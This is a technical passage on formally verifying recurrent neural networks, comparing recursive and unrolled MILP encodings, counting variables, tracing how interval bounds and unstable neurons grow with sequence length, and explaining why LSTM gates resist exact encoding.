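The constraints in the table above are a recursive encoding. A single variable, h_2, is both the output of step 2 and an input of step 3. Each input appears only at the step that uses it. An explicit unrolled network for the same five steps has to carry four inputs past the first layer, three past the second, two past the third and one past the fourth. This requires ten holding neurons, each of which adds at least one variable and one equation.

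Hosseini and Lomuscio introduced this encoding for agents controlled by RNNs and wrote that it needs fewer variables than unrolling, though they gave no counts. The later version by Hosseini and colleagues covers several agents and builds the constraints with a short recursive procedure. To describe the system after t steps, the procedure does the following:

- It creates new variables for the state of the environment and the hidden states of the agents at step t.
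- If t is 0, it requires these variables to lie in the set of starting states, and stops.
- Otherwise, it calls itself for step t − 1 and adds the constraints that link the variables of that step to the new ones.

The linking constraints contain the whole cell, including its ReLUs, so after t calls the solver receives t copies of the cell. The recursive method avoids repetition within and between these copies, but it still creates them. It sounds like a way of avoiding copies because both groups use "unrolling" for the explicit network.

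Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, likewise describe their exact method as working "without unrolling". They compute the set of states that a system of connected ReLU RNNs can reach and represent it as a hybrid zonotope. A hybrid zonotope is described by linear equations over variables that either range from −1 to 1 or take only the values −1 and 1, much like the solution set of a MILP. At each time step, their algorithm adds a description of every layer's ReLUs, with a two-valued variable for each neuron whose bounds lie on both sides of zero. The full description therefore still includes one copy of each layer per time step, even though the algorithm builds no feed-forward network.

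Researchers also use this chain for feed-forward controllers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) represents a controlled system over T steps as T subgraphs joined by state nodes. Each subgraph contains the controller, an enclosure of the nonlinear dynamics and a linear layer that computes the next state. An earlier tool, OvertPoly, translated such a graph into MILP constraints. The 2026 method instead applies bound propagation and branch and bound to it, so the chained form works with more than one kind of solver. With a recurrent controller, the nodes between subgraphs would also have to include the hidden state.

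All these methods depend on the later step using the same variables as the earlier one. In the closed-loop version of the running example, when the network outputs h, the environment returns 3 − h as the next input. The second sum is h_1 + (3 − h_1), which is always 3. If an encoding stored only the ranges of h_1 and the next input, both 0 to 3, it would allow the second sum to be anything from 0 to 6.

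Hosseini and Lomuscio write their algorithm with separate sets for the environment's states and the network's values. Taken literally, the algorithm would combine any reachable state with any reachable action and lose completeness. Linking the variables in the MILP prevents this. Hosseini and colleagues make the link explicit by defining the reachable set over pairs of environment state and hidden state. Zhang and Xu do the same by merging the equations of two sets, so the result contains only combinations that can occur together.

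Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small network. Its two inputs, x_1 and x_2, are between 0 and 1 at every step, and its state z starts at 0:

y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)

new z = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + old z)

The property is that z is at most 2 after three steps. Separate ranges for y_1 and y_2 allow y_1 to be 1 while y_2 is 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3, which is too weak to prove the property. But both neurons read the same inputs, and y_1 can never exceed y_2, so z is 0 at every step. In the MILP, both neurons share the variables x_1 and x_2, so it proves the property.

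### How fast the constraints multiply

The recursive encoding grows linearly with the number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues prove that encoding the system after t steps takes at most t + 1 times as many variables as encoding one step, and that the same bound holds for the integer variables alone. The extra 1 accounts for the starting state.

RNSVerify's constraint problems grow much faster. Akintunde and colleagues counted the variables in the MILPs it generated for the pendulum, whose agent has 16 hidden neurons. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many variables a recursive encoding of the same system would need.

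| Steps | Input on start | Input on demand | Recursive (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 544 |
| 3 | 1,455 | 1,055 | 815 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 1,086 |
| 5 | 3,917 | 2,237 | 1,357 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 1,628 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 1,899 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 2,170 |

With input on demand, going from one step to two adds 347 variables, and the next three steps add 435, 535 and 647. These increases grow by 88, 100 and 112, each 12 more than the last. This third difference stays 12 to the end of the column, and with input on start it is 64 throughout. A sequence with a constant, nonzero third difference is a cubic polynomial, so both columns grow exactly as a cubic in the number of steps.

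The numbers of constraints follow the same pattern. They rise from 336 to 6,181 with input on demand and from 336 to 13,881 with input on start, with third differences of 15 and 80 respectively. The one exception is the entry for two steps with input on start, which is printed as 736, the same as the number of variables. A value of 911 would fit the pattern, so 736 is probably a copying error.

The cubic comes from two kinds of repetition that multiply. First, the procedure adds a complete unrolled network in every round, which makes n(n + 1)/2 copies of the cell in all. Second, each of these networks carries its unused inputs from layer to layer. A network of length k holds k − 1 inputs after its first layer, k − 2 after its second, and so on, for a total of k(k − 1)/2. Summing over all lengths from 1 to n gives (n − 1)n(n + 1)/6 held inputs. For eight steps, there are 36 copies of the cell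 and 84 held inputs.

The input-on-demand column fits this explanation exactly. For n steps, the number of variables is

2 + 207n + 64 · n(n + 1)/2 + 12 · (n − 1)n(n + 1)/6

The 2 is presumably the pendulum's starting angle and velocity, and the 207 covers the environment and everything else that occurs once per step. Each copy of the cell takes 64 variables, or four per hidden neuron, and each held input takes 12. For eight steps, the four terms are 2, 1,656, 2,304 and 1,008, for a total of 4,970. A recursive encoding with the same number of variables per neuron would have one copy of the cell per step and no held inputs, so it would take 2 + 271n variables, as shown in the last column of the table. Over 50 steps, the horizon of the cruise-control task, the formulas give about 342,000 variables with input on demand and 13,600 with the recursive encoding.

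Input on start needs more variables because each held item has 16 entries, one per hidden neuron, and takes 64 variables instead of 12. This alone would give 9,338 variables for eight steps. One extra group of 16 neurons in every layer after the first would add exactly the remaining 1,792, so the tool seems to have kept one group longer than the construction requires.

The figure of 12 suggests that the agent had three inputs at four variables each, although the paper lists only the angle and the velocity. The agent may have read the cosine and sine of the angle along with the velocity, as in the standard version of the pendulum task.

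RNSVerify appears to encode holding neurons as ReLUs, each with its own 0-or-1 variable. Each holding neuron adds four variables and five constraints, about the same as each ReLU in the 2018 tool for memoryless agents, whose encoding RNSVerify reuses. For that tool, Akintunde and colleagues report about 973 variables, 246 of them 0-or-1, and 1,214 constraints per step. If RNSVerify does encode holding neurons this way, it would turn negative carried values into 0 unless it shifts them first. A shift changes only the constants, so the counts can't be used to tell whether it does.

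The 2018 tool chains one copy of the agent and one copy of the environment per step, and its problems grow linearly with the number of steps. Its agent is memoryless and needs only the current state, so there is no history to rebuild. Closing the loop therefore doesn't explain why the RNN problem grows so fast.

How fast an unrolled query grows therefore depends on how it is written. A single explicit unrolled network with one output grows quadratically because of the held inputs. Rebuilding the network in every round would also be quadratic, even without held inputs. Jacoby and colleagues draw each input connected directly to its own copy, and they count (t − 1)·n new neurons for t steps and n memory units, which is linear in t. They still consider unrolling infeasible for long sequences, because the worst-case solving time is exponential in the number of neurons. The recursive encoding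 removes the quadratic and cubic terms, but the worst case remains exponential.

Repeated copies can also weaken the solver's first estimate. In the recursive encoding of two steps of the closed-loop running example, the second sum is h_1 + (3 − h_1), so h_1 cancels. If the second round rebuilds the network, it computes the first hidden state again in a new variable, h_1', and the second sum becomes h_1' + (3 − h_1). The two hidden states are equal once the solver has fixed the 0-or-1 variables, but they can differ in the first linear program. For a starting input of 0, each can be anything from 0 to 1.5, so the second sum ranges from 1.5 to 4.5, although its only true value is 3. The solver may have to split cases to recover the equality, which the recursive encoding includes from the start.

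### What the copies have in common

Even the recursive encoding writes out the same weights at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) describes the unrolled network as a feed-forward network whose layers all share the same parameters. A feed-forward verifier normally does not use this sharing and treats the T matrices like those of any other T-layer network.

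This does not affect correctness, but the verifier has to derive the same facts about the cell again at each step. In the running example, if a state is at least c, where c is positive, the previous state must be at least c − 3. The SMT proof above used this fact at every step. If the solver checks the five alternatives one after another, it makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 such deductions. A tool that detected that the copies are identical could prove the fact once and reuse it.

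Such reuse needs care because copies with equal weights can have different bounds. A fact proved for all sums from −3 to 15 also holds at step 1, where the sums lie between −3 and 3, but a fact proved only for the step 1 range may fail at step 5. The inequality h_t ≤ h_(t−1) + 3z_t holds at every step, since it depends only on the input's range and on the state never being negative.

Jacoby and colleagues take the idea furthest and replace all T copies with one. They turn the old hidden state into an ordinary input and add another input, t, for the time. They then need an invariant, a statement about the old state that remains true from step to step. For the running example it is

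old state ≤ 3(t − 1)

This is the earlier limit of 3t, stated for the old state. The verifier checks the induction step with a query that searches for a case in which the old state obeys the limit and the new state exceeds 3t. No such case exists. A second query checks whether the output can be 16 when the old state obeys the limit and t is between 1 and 5. It cannot, because the output is at most 3t. Both queries use a network with a single copy of the cell, however long the sequence is.

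Because every step uses the same weights, the invariant can be checked once instead of separately for each step. This also requires the conditions on inputs and outputs to be the same at every step, or to depend on time in a way the query can express. Jacoby and colleagues assume in their main construction that the conditions are the same at every step. Fixing only the fifth input at −3, for example, would break that assumption.

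The single copy over-approximates the network because it replaces the exact history with a range for each memory value. When the verifier finds a solution, it may therefore rely on a previous state that the network never reaches. Jacoby and colleagues proved 1,919 of their 2,850 robustness queries using the single copy. For the other 931, they could not tell whether the network was vulnerable or the invariant was too weak. Unrolling keeps the exact history, so each of those queries would have a definite answer if the solver could finish.

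## How unstable neurons and the search grow with sequence length

Unrolling an RNN with n hidden units over T steps produces a network with nT ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so there are at most 2^(nT) combinations. Once a solver fixes each ReLU as active or inactive, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and one linear program is enough to check that combination. For 128 units and 32 steps, the maximum is 2^4096 combinations, a number with 1,234 digits.

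The actual search can be far smaller, because only unstable neurons need two cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on faster branch and bound, gives the worst case as 2^U subproblems for U unstable neurons. In the running example, the inputs lie between −3 and 3, so every sum can be negative or positive and all five ReLUs are unstable. If the inputs lay between 1 and 3 instead, no sum could be negative, and no neuron would be unstable at any sequence length.

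Even 2^U can greatly overstate how much search is needed. In the running example, all 32 combinations occur for some input, but the bounds alone prove that the output is at most 15, as shown earlier. These bounds are exact because no weight is negative, so the largest inputs always produce the largest state.

### Worst-case complexity

As Marzari and Marchesini recall, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

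1 − ReLU(r − p − q)

The result is 0 if p and q are false and r is true, and 1 otherwise. Adding the results for all clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses, so deciding whether the output can reach the total number of clauses is the same as solving 3-SAT. Running the network is also a quick way to check a counterexample, so the verification problem is NP-complete.

Verification can be hard even without long sequences, because a single step can encode a whole 3-SAT problem. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves this for closed loops with feed-forward agents, in which the environment may have several possible next states. Proving that such a system stays safe for k steps is coNP-complete, even for k = 1.

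The same paper gives higher bounds for a richer language, bounded CTL, which can mix "on every path" with "on some path". For example, it can express that whatever happens at the first step, some continuation reaches the goal. Verifying these properties is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. It is also in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems for which an exponentially long computation can confirm a proposed counterexample.

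To encode "on every path", the constraints need a separate copy of everything that follows for each possible next state. With b next states at each of k steps, this can take b^k copies. A safety property avoids this growth because the solver receives its negation, which is satisfied by a single violating path. Queries about a single bad run of an unrolled RNN avoid it in the same way.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, examine the role of the horizon. They repeatedly apply one ReLU network, whose layers have at most four neurons, to its own output. There are no further inputs after the starting state. The question is whether some starting state in a given box leads to a given region within T steps. The answer depends on how the query specifies T:

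- If T is in unary, as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is in binary, it is NEXP-complete, because a few dozen digits can stand for more steps than any computer could carry out.
- If there is no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable.

An unrolled query contains one copy of the cell per step, so its length grows with T, as in the unary case. The result also means that narrow networks are not easy to verify in general, although in this construction each application of the network may pass through many layers.

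The proof stores the tape of a Turing machine in the digits of a number and multiplies that number by 4 whenever the tape moves, so small differences grow quickly. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that networks that cannot enlarge differences are easier to verify over very long horizons. They also leave open how the complexity depends on the number of unstable neurons, and they note that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. An engineer cannot infer from NP-completeness whether a thirtieth step will add a second to the solving time or double it, because that depends on the bounds.

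### How the bounds widen

Suppose each input entry may differ from its nominal value by at most e, and let r_t be the vector of the largest possible changes in the hidden units at step t. The sum entering each unit combines old states and inputs. In the worst case, all their changes push the sum in the same direction, so the absolute values of the weights determine the total. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the same limit holds for the new state:

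r_t = |W_h| r_(t−1) + |W_x| e

The bars make every negative weight positive, and e is a vector with that value in every entry. The starting state is fixed, so r_0 = 0.

For a single unit with W_x = 1 and a recurrent weight of w, where w is positive, this becomes

r_t = e(1 + w + w² + … + w^(t−1))

The table gives the result for e = 0.01.

| Recurrent weight | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
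|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 66 |

With a weight of 0.5, each input's effect fades, and the total change never exceeds 0.02. With a weight of 1, every step adds another 0.01. With a weight of 1.5, the change from the first input alone grows more than 2,000-fold by step 20. These changes can occur as long as the unit stays active, so the wide bounds correctly describe a sensitive network.

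With several units, the bounds can also widen when the network itself is not sensitive. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with two units and no activation function:

new h_1 = 0.6(h_1 + h_2) + x/2

new h_2 = 0.6(h_2 − h_1) + x/2

Ignoring the input, each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 85% of its length. If every input is between −e and e, the state never moves further than 4.7e from zero. But the interval bounds reach 2.5e(1.2^t − 1) after t steps, which is about 93e after 20 steps and more than 22,000e after 50.

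The error appears after two steps. The first unit affects its own later value directly, with a factor of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and through the second unit, with a factor of −0.36. These effects cancel, but interval arithmetic drops the minus sign and adds them, giving 0.72. Geometrically, the bounds form a square with sides parallel to the axes. Each step turns the square, and the new bounds must form a larger square to contain it. Xie and Alanwar call this the wrapping effect, a term from older work on interval arithmetic. They prove that it does not occur in such linear systems if no recurrent weight is negative or if each unit feeds back only into itself.

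A common stability condition is therefore not enough to keep interval bounds narrow. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* requires the norm of W_h to be below 1, so that the recurrent weights cannot increase the distance between two states. Xie and Alanwar's example satisfies this condition, with a norm of 0.85, but its interval bounds still grow without limit. Intervals are guaranteed to stay bounded if the largest eigenvalue of |W_h| is below 1, but in this example it is 1.2.

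Methods that keep track of relations between neurons can do better. The Lipschitz paper uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to bound how sensitive the last output of an RNN can be to changes in its inputs or starting state. The paper tests this method on 100 tanh RNNs that predict the water levels in three tanks. For one step, the certified bound was less than 1% above the highest sensitivity that a search found. For long sequences, the gap settled at about 30%, which the paper attributes mainly to accumulating approximation errors.

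### From wide bounds to unstable neurons

A ReLU is unstable if its sum can change by more than the nominal sum's distance from zero, so the interval's position matters as well as its width. Marzari and Marchesini use the same one-neuron network as the running example, with two inputs that may differ by up to 1 from their nominal values of 1 and 2. The state lies between 0 and 2 after the first step and between 1 and 5 after the second. The interval doubles in width, but neither sum can be negative, so both ReLUs are stable.

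In a large network, some nominal sums will usually lie close to zero, and wider intervals around the sums include zero for more units. An example is a network of 100 units that each feed back only into themselves, with the weights and perturbation from the table above. If the nominal sums are spread evenly between −2 and 2 at every step, the unstable share at step t is r_t/2, up to a maximum of 1.

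| Recurrent weight | Unstable after 20 steps | Unstable after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 of 2,000 | 39 of 4,000 |
| 1 | 105 of 2,000 | 410 of 4,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,145 of 2,000 | 3,145 of 4,000 |

With a weight of 0.5, the number of unstable neurons grows in proportion to the horizon. With a weight of 1, it grows with the square of the horizon until all the neurons in a step are unstable. With a weight of 1.5, every neuron is unstable from step 12 onwards. The worst-case search grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, so even with a weight of 0.5, doubling the horizon increases it from 2^19 cases to 2^39.

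These figures are upper estimates, because a ReLU that is certainly inactive outputs 0, which removes the uncertainty its unit has built up. No one seems to have published counts of unstable neurons per time step for trained RNNs, so it is unclear which row of the table is closest to a typical network.

There is more direct evidence that loose bounds slow a solver over several steps. In the 2021 paper on closed loops, Akintunde and colleagues verify a feed-forward agent that crosses a small grid of slippery ice, where each move can end on any of three tiles. They prove in two ways that the agent never falls into a hole within eight steps. The first uses a single MILP, whose bounds must cover all three possible next tiles at once, and took 3,476 seconds. The second creates a separate problem for each sequence of slips and took 10 seconds. Because the starting tile is known, every later state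 in each problem is also known exactly, and the bounds alone ruled out a fall in every case.

The number of separate problems also grows with the number of steps, since three possible tiles per move give 3^8 = 6,561 sequences for eight steps. From six steps to ten, each additional step roughly tripled the running time. But the single MILP was much slower, and for nine steps it did not finish within an hour. Akintunde and colleagues attribute this mainly to its loose bounds.

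### A lost dependence and adaptive splitting

The earlier two-input network of Hosseini and colleagues computes y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1), y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and new z = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + old z). It shows how bounds can classify neurons as unstable even though they never switch. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval bounds give the following ranges.

| Step | Sum into y_1 | Sum into y_2 | Sum into z | New z |
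|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 3 | 0 to 3 |

These bounds prove the property (z is at most 2) for the first two steps but fail to prove it for the third, although z is always 0. They don't account for y_1 and y_2 sharing the input x_2, which would have to be 1 for y_1 to reach 1 and 0 for y_2 to be 0. The recurrent connection adds the same error again at every step.

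The intervals are still useful because they show that the sum into y_2 is never negative, so this ReLU is always active and the solver can replace y_2 with x_1 + x_2. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. Before the MILP solver starts, a quick pass of bound propagation finds ReLUs that are certainly active or inactive. The encoding then replaces each active ReLU with its input sum and each inactive one with 0, so they no longer need big-M constraints or 0-or-1 variables. Over three steps, this reduces the 0-or-1 variables from nine to six and their possible combinations from 512 to 64. The result stays exact because the removed cases could never occur.

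The remaining problem can be solved by hand. At step 1, the sum into z is −2x_1 if x_2 is at least x_1, and −x_1 − x_2 otherwise. Neither can be positive, so z is 0 after step 1, and the same argument applies to each later step. A solver that proves z = 0 before moving on checks two cases per step, or 40 for 20 steps. If it keeps the two cases for y_1 separate throughout, it may have to check up to 2^20 combinations, about a million.

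Bound propagation can also keep part of the dependence by using linear expressions in the inputs. For y_1, the best straight line above the ReLU is (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2. Subtracting x_1 + x_2 leaves 1/2 − 3x_1/2 − x_2/2, which is at most 1/2. The bound on z then rises by 0.5 per step instead of 1. It proves the property for the first four steps but fails at the fifth, where it reaches 2.5. The linear bounds only delay the failure because they still approximate the ReLU in y_1.

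Adaptive splitting has the same weakness over long horizons. Where intervals widen with time, it can remove many 0-or-1 variables from the early steps but few from the late ones, which leaves the solver with the fastest-growing part of the problem. Hosseini and colleagues report that their full method is up to ten times as fast as earlier ones, but that speedup also includes the gain from the recursive encoding.

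Zhang and Xu control the size of the problem by limiting the number of two-valued variables directly. They encode only some unstable ReLUs exactly and replace the rest with a linear approximation. The ReLUs they keep exact are those with the largest triangle between the function and its approximation. The triangle's area is −l·u/2 when the neuron's input sum lies between l and u. Because of the approximation, the result may include states that the network cannot reach. The area also grows with the square of the interval's width and does not depend on how much the neuron affects the final output.

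### Splitting a few chosen neurons

Lin and Hong choose neurons by their effect on the output. They start with POPQORN, an earlier method that computes linear bounds for RNNs. If these bounds fail to prove that the classification stays the same, the procedure continues as follows:

1. It scores each unstable neuron at each time step with SHAP, which estimates how much a value contributes to the network's result. Here the result is the score of the original class.
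2. It keeps the five neurons with the highest scores and sorts them by time step.
3. It splits the earliest one into an active and an inactive case, and recomputes the bounds for all later steps in both.
4. If both cases pass, the property is proved. Otherwise it splits the next neuron on the list that is still unstable.

The procedure allows at most 31 splits in each test setting, which is the number needed to split five neurons in every combination.

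Lin and Hong explain the idea with made-up numbers for a two-step network. Before any split, the correct class scores at least 0.18, but another class might reach 0.21. Splitting one neuron at step 1 raises the lower bound to 0.23 and reduces the upper bound to 0.19 in the active case. In the inactive case, the bounds become 0.27 and 0.17. The correct class scores higher in both cases, so an unstable neuron at step 2 does not need to be split.

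Splitting an early ReLU can help more than splitting a late one because every later bound depends on the early state. Suppose one unit has a recurrent weight of 1.5 and runs for 20 steps. Its first input is between −1 and 1, and each later input is −0.5. The first state is between 0 and 1, so the second sum is between −0.5 and 1. The second state is then also between 0 and 1, and the same bounds repeat at every later step, so all 20 ReLUs are unstable. If the verifier splits the first ReLU, the state is 0 in the inactive case, every later sum is −0.5, and the other 19 ReLUs are inactive. The inactive case therefore needs no further splits. The same holds at each later step, so splitting in time order produces 21 cases instead of about a million. Splitting the last ReLU first would leave the 19 earlier ones unstable in both cases.

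This advantage depends partly on the verifier. Lin and Hong's recomputation runs only forward in time. *Closing the Loop* explains that ordinary bound propagation treats each neuron separately and cannot use a split as a constraint on the others. β-CROWN adds such constraints, so a late split can also restrict the inputs and earlier states. The advantage also depends on the network. With a recurrent weight of 0.5, a change at step 1 has almost vanished by step 20, so splitting an early neuron would achieve little. Lin and Hong allow for this by selecting neurons for their influence before sorting them by time, but their experiments do not compare this order with any other.

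They tested the method on plain RNNs with 16 to 128 hidden units, using the first 50 samples of each dataset. One dataset was CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, each cut into a sequence of 8 to 32 steps. For each image, they increased the allowed perturbation in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed, then tried splitting at that size. The table shows how many of the failed proofs splitting recovered for ReLU networks.

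| Hidden units | 8 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 of 43 | 16 of 47 | 16 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 32 | 33 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| 64 | 32 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| 128 | 25 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Across all four network sizes, the share of proofs recovered fell from 60% at 8 steps to about 26% at 32. It fell most steeply for the largest networks, from 25 of 50 to 4 of 50. Results on sequences of pen strokes from handwritten digits were similar. For ReLU networks, the method recovered 58 of 200 proofs at 30 steps and 25 of 200 at 45, although networks with 128 units did slightly better at 45 than at 30.

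Lin and Hong's explanation is that a fixed number of splits removes a smaller part of the error when the sequence is longer. With 128 units, five neurons are about 0.5% of the ReLUs at 8 steps and 0.12% at 32. They also tested small LSTMs on one to seven steps, where total recoveries peaked at two steps and were lowest at seven.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of sequence length. Each length required a separately trained network, and cutting an image into more steps also makes each input smaller. The perturbation at which the first bounds failed may have differed between lengths. A recovered proof is a modest gain, since it may extend the certified perturbation by only 0.001.

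The method is sound but incomplete. If it fails, the input may still be robust, and the table does not show how many of the unrecovered images were robust. A larger budget would help, but the number of cases could grow exponentially. Even splitting every unstable neuron would not make the method complete, because the final bound for each case covers the whole input range, including inputs that belong to other cases. A complete verifier has to enforce all the chosen cases together, for example with a linear program for each combination.

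## LSTM cells and the loss of exact encodings

A solver can settle queries about a ReLU network exactly because the ReLU consists of two straight pieces. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a very common recurrent cell, has no straight pieces. It carries two vectors from step to step: the hidden state h_t and the cell state c_t, which acts as a longer-term memory. Six equations define it:

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f)

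i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o)

g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t−1) + b_g)

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which takes values between 0 and 1, and tanh is a similar S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The products apply to each entry separately. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate g_t to add, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the result the network passes on.

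The table counts the nonlinear operations.

| Operation | Per unit and step | 7 steps of 32 units |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (f, i, o) | 3 | 672 |
| tanh (g and the cell state) | 2 | 448 |
| Product of two variables | 3 | 672 |
| Total | 8 | 1,792 |

A plain ReLU network of the same size has 224 ReLUs. If the cell state starts at zero, the forget gate has no effect at the first step, which removes 64 of the 1,792 operations.

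### Why a MILP cannot express the gates

A MILP cannot encode the sigmoid exactly with a finite number of settings of its integer variables. Once those variables are fixed, only linear constraints remain, and if two points satisfy them, so does every point on the line segment between the two. The sigmoid passes through (0, 0.5) and (2, 0.881), whose midpoint is (1, 0.690), but σ(1) is 0.731. Linear constraints that admit both points therefore also admit a wrong value. No part of the curve is straight, so each setting can admit at most one of its infinitely many points without error. The same argument applies to tanh.

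A product of two variables has no exact MILP form either, because it is curved in some directions. Although xy is linear when one variable is fixed (with y = 0.3, it is 0.3x), along the line x = y it equals x².

The exception is a product in which one factor can only be 0 or 1. A ReLU's output is such a product, z·a, where a is the incoming sum and z is 0 or 1. An LSTM gate also multiplies a value to let it through or block it, but the gate can take any value between 0 and 1.

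Unrolling an LSTM is still exact, because the earlier induction also works with the pair (h_t, c_t) in place of h_t. The error enters when a tool translates the unrolled copies of the cell into constraints that its solver accepts. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that the MILP method of Akintunde and colleagues works only for ReLU networks, not LSTMs.

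### Replacing the curves with short line segments

One way to keep using a MILP solver is to replace each curve with a chain of line segments and use binary variables to select the segment. If each segment has width w and joins two points on the curve, the error is at most w²/8 times the largest second derivative. This bound is about 0.012w² for the sigmoid and 0.096w² for tanh.

For an error of at most 0.001, the sigmoid needs 56 equal segments between −8 and 8, and tanh needs 79 between −4 and 4. Both curves are almost flat outside these ranges. Products need a further step, because a segment approximates a function of one variable. The identity

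xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

turns a product into two squares. If x is a gate and y lies between −1 and 1, each square needs 24 segments for the same accuracy.

One LSTM unit at one step then takes about 470 segments, compared with two for a ReLU. Numbering the segments in binary reduces the number of 0-or-1 variables, from 56 to 6 for a sigmoid, but leaves the number of cases unchanged. The number of segments also rises over time. Each step can add up to 1 to the magnitude of the cell state, so before step 7 it may lie anywhere between −6 and 6. Each square used to encode the cell state's product with the forget gate then needs 103 segments instead of 24.

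The errors also accumulate. Five of the approximations affect the new cell state: the forget gate, the input gate, the candidate and two products. If the old cell state is between −1 and 1, they add an error of about 0.005 per step. The forget gate multiplies the error already in the old cell state. With a forget gate of 0.5, the total error stays below 0.01 however long the sequence is. With 0.9, it reaches 0.026 after seven steps and never exceeds 0.05. With a gate close to 1, it grows by about 0.005 at every step.

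This calculation leaves out the second path, in which an error in h_t changes all the gates at the next step. The earlier formula for an approximate environment covers both paths if L is the factor by which one step of the whole cell can enlarge a difference. If L is 1.5, an error of 0.005 per step becomes 0.16 after seven steps and 33 after 20.

A proof about the approximate network therefore carries over to the LSTM only if the property holds by a margin larger than the accumulated error. As with approximate environments, it is better to include the error in the constraints by allowing each operation's result to lie anywhere within 0.001 of its segment. The solver then accounts for how the errors combine in this particular network, without assuming the worst-case L.

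### Solvers that answer up to a tolerance

SMT solvers for nonlinear real arithmetic accept the LSTM equations without modification. Tarski's procedure could handle the products alone, because it decides every formula built from polynomial equations and inequalities, although it is extremely slow. The sigmoid and tanh add the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in the 1990s that a decision procedure for this case exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

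Practical solvers such as dReal are exact only when they return "unsatisfiable", which proves that no solution exists. Their other answer, "satisfiable up to δ", means that a solution exists if every constraint may be off by a small amount δ. The solver keeps a range for every variable, uses the equations to narrow the ranges, and discards combinations of ranges that contradict an equation. When it can narrow no further, it splits a range in two.

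Suppose a violation requires the first output h_1 of an LSTM unit to be at least 0.7, and the cell state starts at zero. Since h_1 = o_1 · tanh(c_1) and neither factor can reach 1, both must exceed 0.7, so c_1 must exceed 0.867. At the first step c_1 = i_1 · g_1, so both i_1 and g_1 must also exceed 0.867, and the sum entering the candidate's tanh must exceed 1.32. If the allowed inputs cannot produce such a sum, the verifier can prove the query unsatisfiable without splitting.

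The tolerance can turn a true property into an apparent violation. In the one-neuron running example, the largest output after five steps is 15, so a query for an output of at least 15.004 is unsatisfiable. If δ is 0.001, each of the five state equations may be off by that amount and the total can reach 15.005, so the solver may return "satisfiable up to δ". A smaller δ removes this error but makes the solver split further. With a separate variable for each of 1,792 operations, the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

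The same problem arose in the VNN-COMP competition, whose earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a small amount. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that two contradictory answers could both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of standard software. If that output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count against a tool that proved the property.

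### Linear bounds on each operation

Bound propagation encloses each nonlinear operation between a lower and an upper linear function. For a product of two variables, each of these is a plane. Suppose a forget gate f lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the old cell state c between −1 and 1. Then f − 0.4 and c + 1 are both at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives a lower bound on fc, and the other three combinations of limits give the rest:

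fc ≥ −f + 0.4c + 0.4

fc ≥ f + 0.8c − 0.8

fc ≤ f + 0.4c − 0.4

fc ≤ −f + 0.8c + 0.8

At f = 0.6 and c = 0, the true product is 0, but the four planes allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This error of 0.2 is the largest in the range, and it equals a quarter of the product of the two widths, 0.4 and 2.

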